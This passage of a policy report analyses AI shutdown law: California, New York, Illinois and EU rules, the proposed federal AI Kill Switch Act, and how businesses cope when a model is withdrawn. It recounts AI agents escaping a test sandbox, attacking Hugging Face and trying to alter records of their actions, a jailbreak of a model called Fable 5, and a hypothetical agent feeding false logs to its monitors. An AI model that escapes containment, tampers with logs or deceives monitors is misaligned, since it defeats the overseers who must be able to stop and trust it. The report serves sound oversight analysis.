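| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Stolen weights count as an incident | If the theft raises the risk of grave harm | Always | Only if people die or are hurt, or a catastrophe follows |
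| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

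A developer has to explain in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents, and it could choose to include a shutdown procedure there. The procedure would then have some legal force, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. But the developer could later remove the procedure, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

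The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. SB 1047 would have required protections appropriate to the risk, including the risk from highly skilled and well-funded hackers.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer has to explain how it manages the risks they pose, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential and due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Booth's report that no law governed the security of internal tests in July 2026 is right in that California set no security standard, but the state already required companies such as OpenAI to have and follow a plan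 for the risks of internal use.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident leaves out much that matters for shutdown. For example, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt or killed, long after the best time to ask hosting sites to delete leaked copies.

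Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and applies only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their actions during a hacking test, so it is arguable whether the clause applied.

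The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk from their employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The September amendments removed protection for contractors. That now looks like a mistake, since a contractor had set up the test environment at two of the companies whose models reached real systems during tests.

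### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became milder too. In July 2025 it had passed both houses and was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. The California committee's analysis that month described it as requiring independent audits, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows.

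Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates to July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, so New York evidently dropped its audit requirement.

None of these duties requires a developer to be able to stop a model. Audits could help indirectly, but only when a developer has promised a shutdown procedure. If Illinois's auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks, as auditors would have done under California's July 2025 draft, they could ask such a developer to show that its procedure works.

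### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the emergency stop button that many people may have in mind. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI used as a safety component in machinery. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters because cutting the power to a moving machine or a medical device could hurt someone.

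The button stops one product in one place. Suppose the import firm uses the same hosted model to check and pay invoices and to sort job applicants. The applicant software would need a stop button, but the invoice agent probably would not, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a manager pressed the button, the applicant software would stop, but the invoice agent would keep paying suppliers and the model would keep answering the provider's other customers.

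The shutdown switch in SB 1047 would have stopped the model for everyone using the developer's copies, but not copies that others had downloaded. The European rule also covers products built on downloaded weights, because the duty depends on the product, not on who developed the model. A company could stop a recruitment tool running on its own server even if the model came from a Chinese laboratory that had no dealings with the company.

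The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is closer to what the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, although Commerce had to rely on export law for its authority.

Article 14's requirement to provide a stop button does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, a few days before the first original deadline.

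### Why the American shutdown duty disappeared

California legislators did learn how shutdown works. In 2024 they limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controls, and in 2025 the committee wrote that open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". This explains why the duty became narrower, but not why it disappeared. Developers could still carry out the narrower duty, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models within hours in June 2026. Legislators would also have had little reason to add the disclosure in July 2025 if they had concluded that off switches were useless.

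There is better evidence for industry resistance, although most of it concerns the bills as a whole. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (September 2025) lists a dozen changes that Wiener had accepted "to address opposition concerns", including the loss of the audits and the lower fines. The list doesn't name the shutdown disclosure, though an item about simplifying disclosures may cover it. Complying with the disclosure would have cost a company very little, so it seems unlikely that anyone fought hard over it, unless some developers would have been embarrassed to answer "no".

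The governor's administration was also involved in the changes. At the September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's staff. Neither said who had wanted the shutdown disclosure removed.

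Disclosure rules were easier to get signed than a shutdown requirement, but not clearly easier to get through the legislature. SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 while it still had the wider definition of shutdown, and both houses later passed the narrower one. SB 53 began with a vote of 37 to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records 8 votes against the final version. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators based SB 53 on the recommendations of a group he had appointed, which emphasised transparency.

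The shutdown duty seems most likely to have been dropped because it was one part of a large bill that failed for other reasons, and the replacement bill was built around what developers should have to tell the public. The idea still had support, and members of Congress returned to it in July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act.

At the September hearing, legislators asked Wiener whether the bill would stifle innovation, whether criminals would obey it and whether it would reach companies outside California. Nobody asked whether developers could turn their models off, or mentioned that the bill no longer required them to say whether they could.

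## The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. This is a stronger shutdown duty than the one California's legislators had dropped ten months earlier.

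OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face two days earlier, and most coverage treated the bill as a response. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, a week before OpenAI's staff worked out that their agents were responsible. The drafters can't have had that attack in mind, which may explain why the bill fits it so badly.

### What companies would have to be able to do

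Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the detailed rules would come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to require each covered company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky;
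- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. California's SB 1047 specified which copies a shutdown had to include. Under a narrow reading of the federal bill, a company would only need to stop the servers that answer its customers. A broader reading would include training runs and every internal copy. CISA would have to choose between these readings, and the choice matters because the copies OpenAI struggled to find in July were internal.

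The power to suspend a pattern of use would probably be exercised most often, since it doesn't affect other customers. It also indirectly requires some monitoring, because a company can't suspend a pattern it can't recognise, although the bill sets no standard for how well the company must recognise one.

The bill also lists milder measures, which CISA could require companies to have ready when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model's responses, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but under the bill's text CISA only has to consider requiring it.

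Companies would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it. The bill exempts nonpublic information in these reports from federal, state and local freedom of information laws, so the public might never hear about an incident that did not lead to an order.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The Act covers a system only if its developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also run that system, or a product containing it, and offer it to others through an API or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The table applies these conditions to some parties that might hold a copy of a large model.

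| Who has the model | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that sells access to it and earns $500 million a year from it | Yes | It meets every condition |
| A cloud company that resells it | If its own revenue from the model is high enough | It runs the model and offers it to others |
| The import firm, whose invoice agent calls it | No | The firm only uses the model |
| A developer that publishes the weights but runs no service | Probably not | A download is not obviously a hosted service |
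| A thief with a copy of the weights | No | He has no such revenue |

TechTarget, a technology news site, likewise expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major developers and builders of AI systems.

If the revenue condition applies to each model separately, even a very large company's newest model would be exempt until the year after it had earned $500 million. Under this reading, the bill could not have covered Fable 5, which went on sale in June 2026, before January 2027. If a company may add up the revenue from all its large models, Anthropic's earlier models would presumably have meant that the bill covered Fable 5 from the first day. The second reading makes much more sense, but the wording does not rule out the first.

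The $100 million condition would also loosen over time, because as computing gets cheaper, a model that qualified one year might not qualify the next. CISA would have to update both definitions every year, considering small businesses' costs, dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and how developers make their weights available. It could use these updates to close the gaps and to bring in open-weight developers, though only for the copies they run themselves.

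### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. He would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. A covered incident is any of the following, provided that it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

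- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system gets out of control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

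An emergency order requires that a listed incident "has occurred", but only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. Officials could order a model off for hiding an ability from its monitors, before it hurt anyone, but not just because they expected it to misbehave. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, a credible risk allows CISA to require milder measures but does not justify an emergency order.

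The definitions could also cover incidents that are hardly emergencies. The definition of loss of control does not generally require the action to be risky, although Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. If the import firm's bookkeeper told the invoice agent to shut down and it paid one more supplier first, a cautious lawyer at the model's provider might well report it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The bill sets a threshold for deaths and damage and leaves the other cases to officials' judgement.

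An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Most of what follows has a deadline for the company but not for the department:

| Step after an order | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company preserves the weights and usage records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | As soon as practicable |
| The department checks compliance, for example by inspection | No limit |
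| The department reports to Congress | No limit |
| The company asks the department to reconsider | 48 hours |
| The department answers | Five days, after which silence means no |
| The company appeals to a federal court in Washington | 60 days from the order |

A Homeland Security order stays in force while the department reconsiders it, and it has no expiry date. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, so a company under one would have to ask what would persuade the department to lift it. Members of the House asked the same question about the Commerce Department when it restricted Fable 5 in June.

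Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators need to study the model and the company may want to repair it. But the dangerous model still exists after the shutdown, and the bill doesn't require the company to guard it. OpenAI voluntarily encrypted its prototype in July.

#### The price of refusing

A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would have to hold a hearing first, and small violations that a company corrected within 30 days would not count.

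These fines would be severe for a company at the bottom of the bill's range, which earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company also loses revenue when it switches a model off. If the model brings in more than $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, that loss would exceed the fines. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge's order would be much harder to treat as a business expense. That power may do more than the fines to make the largest companies comply.

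### Would it have reached the July attack?

The sponsors say in their announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the OpenAI test and the suspension of Fable 5. Neither would probably have counted as a covered incident.

The July attack began in a hacking test with set tasks, which is hard to call anything but structured testing. On this view, everything the agents did, including the break-in at Hugging Face, was part of the test, so the exclusion for structured testing applies. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, criticizes the bill for omitting the scenarios that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes another difficulty, that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the prototype.

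There is also a reasonable argument that the bill would cover the incident. The bill excludes what happens inside a test, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Its definition of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, also requires "a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI would presumably be a covered company because of the models it sells, and the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include the unreleased prototype.

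The words "or other structured testing" weaken this argument. Red-teaming already means structured testing in a controlled environment, so the extra words seem to cover less controlled tests. That makes exclusion the more natural reading, even though it would strangely let a company avoid an emergency order because its agents attacked a third party during a test. Congress could fix this by excluding only what happens on computers that the tester owns or has permission to attack.

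Without the exclusion, the attack would probably have qualified. Nobody died, and nobody has reported damage close to $100 million, but the agents tried to alter records of their own actions and pursued access OpenAI never intended them to have.

Even then, the reporting deadline would have been too late. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, six days after it had shut down the last version it found. If the 15-day reporting period had started on July 5, when staff discovered that agents had broken into an internal service, the deadline would have been July 20, a week after the agents left Hugging Face's systems. To issue an order earlier, officials would have had to learn of the danger from someone other than OpenAI. Hugging Face published its disclosure by July 16, but it did not know whose agents they were, and an emergency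 order has to go to a particular company.

### Would a jailbreak count?

In June the government acted on a report that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Their work appears to fit the bill's definition of red-teaming, which includes adversarial methods of finding out how people might misuse a system. Fable had also done what the researchers asked, and had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or hurt anyone.

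A report of a jailbreak, with no attack, most likely falls outside the bill. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission, but in a jailbreak the user gets around the restrictions and the model follows the user's goal. Someone could still argue that the jailbreak counts because Anthropic never intended Fable to write exploits, so a Fable that writes them is pursuing an unintended goal. That argument would be stronger after a real attack with $100 million in damage, because the developer would not have intended that conduct.

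Officials' one other option would be to identify the jailbreak as a risky pattern of use, which the company would have to be able to suspend. Anthropic did roughly this in June when it trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. The bill requires the company to have this ability but doesn't clearly require it to act whenever officials name a pattern.

The bill would not limit the Commerce Department's powers, so export law would still be available. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Rozenshtein's essay on the June order, describes enormous power over advanced AI without a coherent legal framework for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply a framework for models that disobey instructions. Officials worried about a model being used by the wrong people, such as Chinese intelligence officers, would still have good reason to use export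 law again, and the bill's new appeal process would not apply.

The bill also does not require companies to secure their weights or put their agents in sandboxes. A model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights counts as out of control, but theft of the weights by a person does not even require a report. If officials learned of the theft, an order to the developer would not affect the thief's copy.

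### The case for the bill

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making payments or controlling transport, and that people need a dependable way to stop it. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) bases much of the case on the OpenAI test. Lieu also said in a television interview that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Moran puts more emphasis on stewardship, arguing that AI should keep advancing but humans should keep the ability to control it.

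The best argument for the bill seems to come from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June, but nothing required it to have that ability, and a company under commercial pressure might not build it. The bill would make every covered company prepare before an emergency. The bill would be more convincing if it made companies show in advance that their switches worked, but it requires checks only after an order.

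ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the danger of superintelligent AI, also endorsed the bill. Its American director, Connor Leahy, said that the government must have the power to shut down AIs that threaten national security. He called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and added that addressing the risk of human extinction needs more work. His reservation is sensible because the bill relies on companies being able to stop their own systems, while ControlAI worries about systems that nobody could stop.

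Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that developers with good controls will sell more because customers will trust them with more important work. That may be true, but the announcement lists no AI companies among the supporters.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also cites the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of voters support "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". This overstates the finding. The institute says its question did not specify a mechanism, so the figure shows support for an off switch in general but not for this bill.

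### Objections to the bill

Three months after the bill appeared, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, along with a list of incidents and possible measures. It is vaguer about what a shutdown includes, as the missing definition shows.

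The bill is weakest on evidence. The Secretary has to determine that an incident occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof and does not require him to show the company his evidence. In June, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the same could happen under this bill. The company could ask for reconsideration, but the request would go to the department that issued the order. Court review is a real improvement on the process in June, provided that the judges move quickly, because a company might lose weeks of business before they ruled.

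#### Attackers and the switch

CyberScoop's article calls the kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip does not work very well. The chip gave the government its own access to encrypted messages, whereas under the bill Homeland Security would rely on the company to carry out its order. Companies that host a model can already turn it off, so the bill mostly requires companies to keep an ability that many of them have. The article itself concedes that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

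The objection still has some merit, because a company that must be able to stop every copy quickly may put that power into a single control panel, and an attacker who got into it could cut off every customer at once. The bill does not require companies to protect the panel, for instance by making two people approve a shutdown. Within 180 days, CISA would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, which could include such protections, but the standards would be voluntary.

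The opposite danger is that the switch fails when someone needs it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. If a company's only switch depended on those passwords, the company would have to cut the power or the network instead. The bill leaves room for CISA to require such a fallback but does not mention one.

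The CyberScoop article also argues that CISA would have too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. Both objections are reasonable, but they are in tension because CISA could replace poor measures only by using its discretion. The article recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. Congress could pass all three alongside a shutdown duty.

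#### Customers who depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that rely on a covered model. The bill partly addresses this concern. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and it may require companies to have a backup or an earlier model ready. A company under an order would also have to notify its users where practicable.

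The duty to consider critical infrastructure applies to the rules but not to emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident. If a model that helps run hospital wards hid one of its abilities from a monitor, the bill would require the Secretary to weigh how serious the concealment was, but not how stopping the model would affect the wards. A one-sentence amendment could require the Secretary to weigh both.

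TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to ask for shutdown and other intervention capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors, without waiting for a law. A hospital would also want to know which older model would take over after a shutdown, and whether its staff had ever tried working with that model.

Foreign customers are harder to reassure. CyberScoop's article asks why another government would run American agents when their makers must keep a kill switch ready for the US government. Those governments learned in June that the US can cut them off without this bill. A published procedure might worry them less than a surprise letter, although the bill gives foreign users no say in it.

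### Rival bills and California's return to the off switch

By late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a better position. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18, and that Democrats will control the House in January.

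The bill also competes with the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would let states keep more protective laws. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond the federal standard, and his own bill overrides state law only on the disclosure of companies' confidential information. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than either bill by banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development.

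According to the blogger Goryachev, Casar and Representative Doris Matsui also led a group of 31 members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI on August 10 to ask how it would stop a model. OpenAI replied on September 2 that an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, and that a person then decides what to do. Goryachev points out that a business running agents on somebody else's model can shut down only its own part of the system.

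Software firms have begun to sell controls for that part. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials that an agent needs, so it does not rely on the agent to stop itself. A control like this would be more useful to the import firm than the AI Kill Switch Act, because the firm could stop its invoice agent without waiting for the provider or the government.

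California has returned to the idea that its governor vetoed. On September 18, Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) promised progress towards a "kill switch". According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order asked experts to consider an emergency shutoff, along with independent audits, but did not create a kill switch.

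*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on November 18. Companies would have to develop independently verified plans for containing risks and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown, a power SB 1047 would not have given any official. The proposal also includes baseline standards for all AI companies, which addresses Newsom's main complaint about the earlier bill.

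As written, California's recommendations address the July attack better than the federal bill does. They would require independent testing during training and development as well as after release, so a company could not keep a dangerous prototype hidden by never selling it. Someone would also verify the shutdown plan before an emergency. But the recommendations are not yet a bill, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor and the legislature will have to decide what counts as an emergency, who may declare one and which copies a company must be able to stop.

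## Which controls are demanded, which are neglected, and why

California's recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act would both let officials order a company to switch off its model. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two similar bills from other members of Congress in September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under the second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for controlling agents. A shutdown order to a developer works mainly through access revocation, which the table compares with the other controls.

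| Control | What it stops | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it cannot reach | Do polls ask about it? | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access revocation | Use of a hosted model, by one account or by everyone | The provider, and resellers for their own copies | Within hours for Fable 5 | Downloaded and stolen copies | Only as part of an unspecified "off switch" | No American law does; the EU can request a model's withdrawal |
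| Weight security | Theft of a model | The developer and its cloud companies | Takes years to build, and must be ready before a theft | Copies already outside, such as those of GLM-5.3 | Yes, as cybersecurity, which 70% supported in June | California requires a description; the EU requires "adequate" protection |
| Sandboxing | An agent's access to other systems | Whoever runs the agent | At once, if it has no gaps | Whatever may cross the boundary, as in OpenAI's July test | No question found | No specific duty found |
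| Monitoring | Nothing, unless it leads to a block or a shutdown | Whoever runs the model | Moments for a classifier, days or weeks for human review | Copies on other people's computers, and tests that nobody monitors | Yes, in general terms | Not directly, though companies need it to report incidents |
| Physical and chip-level shut-off | Everything running on a site or a chip | Data centres and utilities, or chip makers if they add a switch | Minutes if the operator is willing | Copies elsewhere, and buildings with backup power | Only as part of an unspecified "off switch" | No; the EU's stop button covers single products, from December 2027 |

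In a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at six or more out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). But the question was about oversight by a body such as the government or a nonprofit, so the answers do not show that people would accept a company storing and reading their conversations, which is how much of today's monitoring works.

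Cutting the power is probably the easiest control to picture, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even after the electricity was cut, backup power could keep the building running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

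Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary firm that licenses a developer's closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs to hide the break-ins from its monitoring. The developer cannot switch this copy off, even though it never published the weights and nobody stole them. A power cut might help here because investigators could find the machines. It would be much less useful against an agent that could move to other computers before officials acted, a case that Colgan and colleagues set aside.

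They also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, set out what officials would have to know before issuing a useful order:

- where the incident is coming from;
- which action would halt it with the least disruption;
- who controls that action, and how to contact them;
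- how to check that it worked.

Hugging Face could not have answered even the first of these questions when it disclosed the July attack.

### A test for neglect

A control shows signs of neglect when pollsters do not ask about it, no law requires it, or nobody independent checks it. These signs show where the public and legislators have paid little attention. They do not measure how much companies do in private, and a control may be missing from the law for a good reason. The table shows which of these signs apply to six controls that could have helped in the cases of 2026.

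| Control | Polls | Law | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Asked about as cybersecurity | Disclosure in California, a general standard in the EU | Few so far; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Isolation of internal tests | None found | California requires a plan for the risks of internal use | At some companies, by agreement |
| Identity checks for targeted cut-offs | None found | None found for AI providers | None found |
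| A shared severity standard | None found | None; the existing scales are industry drafts | None found |
| Warnings between companies | None found | State laws require reports to governments | None found |
| Continuity plans for customers | None found | General duties for some European industries | Some, through ordinary audits |

Pollsters and legislators neglect weight security less than the other controls, but outsiders seldom get to test it. The number of people who could test it should grow, because in September California passed laws to certify organisations that assess AI models and to create a registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California. A state executive order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. In the order, the state also asked experts whether large developers should have to host such organisations in their laboratories, so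 evidently developers don't have to yet.

An auditor that depends on a laboratory for access may also hesitate to criticise it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The experts who advised the governor suggest that the state could license auditors and assign them to companies. This would make the checks more independent, but the state would need staff who could judge the auditors' quality.

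Identity checks show all three signs of neglect, even though June's order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone because these checks were missing. Neglecting them is hardest to justify for the small group of customers who want a model to do risky security work.

The lack of a severity standard also made the June order blunter. Lieu complains that the government had no defined thresholds and no options between "do nothing" and a shutdown "felt around the world". His bill provides a range of responses, from slowing a model down to switching it off, but no severity scale for choosing among them, so two officials could reasonably respond to the same incident with very different orders.

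#### The value of a quick warning

Warnings between companies may be the easiest of the six controls to improve. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and within two days Anthropic had searched its own records, found suspicious activity and stopped its cybersecurity tests. A contractor's mistake had left the internet connection open in tests at both Anthropic and Meta, so a prompt warning about one company's tests could have protected the other's.

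Lost Coast Outpost reports that California's experts want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. On July 5, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had broken into an internal service. If a 48-hour rule had covered such break-ins, OpenAI would have had to report this one by July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Nobody knew then which company the agents would attack, so the state could have issued only a general warning, and only if it had arranged to pass reports on. But that might still have led companies like Hugging Face to look for intruders sooner.

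### When customers lose a model

For businesses, the suspension of Fable 5 was a fairly mild first experience of losing a model. *Total Recall*, from the American research firm Forrester, judges substantial disruption unlikely because most businesses had not yet built Fable into their products. The suspension order came three days after the launch. A model that had been on sale for a year would be much harder to replace, because staff would have arranged their work around it and might be out of practice at working without it.

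To be ready, a business first has to know which of its processes use the model, including those hidden inside a supplier's software, and then decide what would take over each one. Gartner, another research firm, advises managers to separate processes that a different model could handle from those that are valuable mainly because they use the most capable one. Work in the second group may have to "fail back" to people.

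The obvious replacement is an older model from the same provider. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions this option, and most Fable users relied on it in June. But Gartner warns company boards that it is rarely enough for critical work, partly because businesses combine several models to get a result. The older model may also be shut down at the same time. When OpenAI found out what its prototype had done, it shut down the whole family of related models. An order covering a fault shared by several versions would cut customers off from both the new model and the old one.

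A second provider gives better protection, and Forrester considers it a continuity risk to rely on a single source for an advanced model. It advises against simply switching to a European or Chinese provider, because their models also carry export-control risks. Running an open-weight model on the firm's own machines protects better against a sudden withdrawal than adding or switching providers, but the firm then has to supply the hardware, maintenance and safeguards. Most firms probably need this only for a few processes.

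The bookkeeper at the import firm from the earlier examples could take over the same morning, as long as she still knew how to check an invoice and had a list of the payments in progress.

#### Hospitals and utilities

A hospital would find it harder to return the work to its staff. As an invented example, suppose a hosted model drafts 600 discharge letters a day. A doctor spends three minutes checking each draft, but would need 15 minutes to write the letter alone. Losing the model would add 120 hours of work a day, or eight-hour shifts for 15 doctors. The hospital can rely on staff to take over only if it has enough doctors available to cover those hours.

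The hospital could send discharge letters late for a few days. If the model also warned nurses when a patient was getting worse, the hospital would immediately need an older warning system that it had kept running, or enough nurses to check patients more often. It would also have to practise the change before any shutdown.

An electricity company that used a model to forecast demand could return to its previous software if somebody still maintained it. If the model also operated equipment as an agent, losing it halfway through a task could be dangerous. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants already have standardised systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The electricity company would need a similar system to move its equipment to a safe setting when the agent stopped responding, and operators who could then run the equipment by hand.

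Governments could make these emergencies less abrupt by drawing up a list of hospitals and utilities in advance and letting them keep a model for a few days longer than everyone else. The Commerce Department used a list of approved organisations in June, when it partly relented and restored their access to Mythos 5. Extra time would suit a case like June's, in which officials feared what certain users might do. It would be a bad idea if the model itself were misbehaving, because hospitals should be among the first to stop using it.

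#### Who has planned

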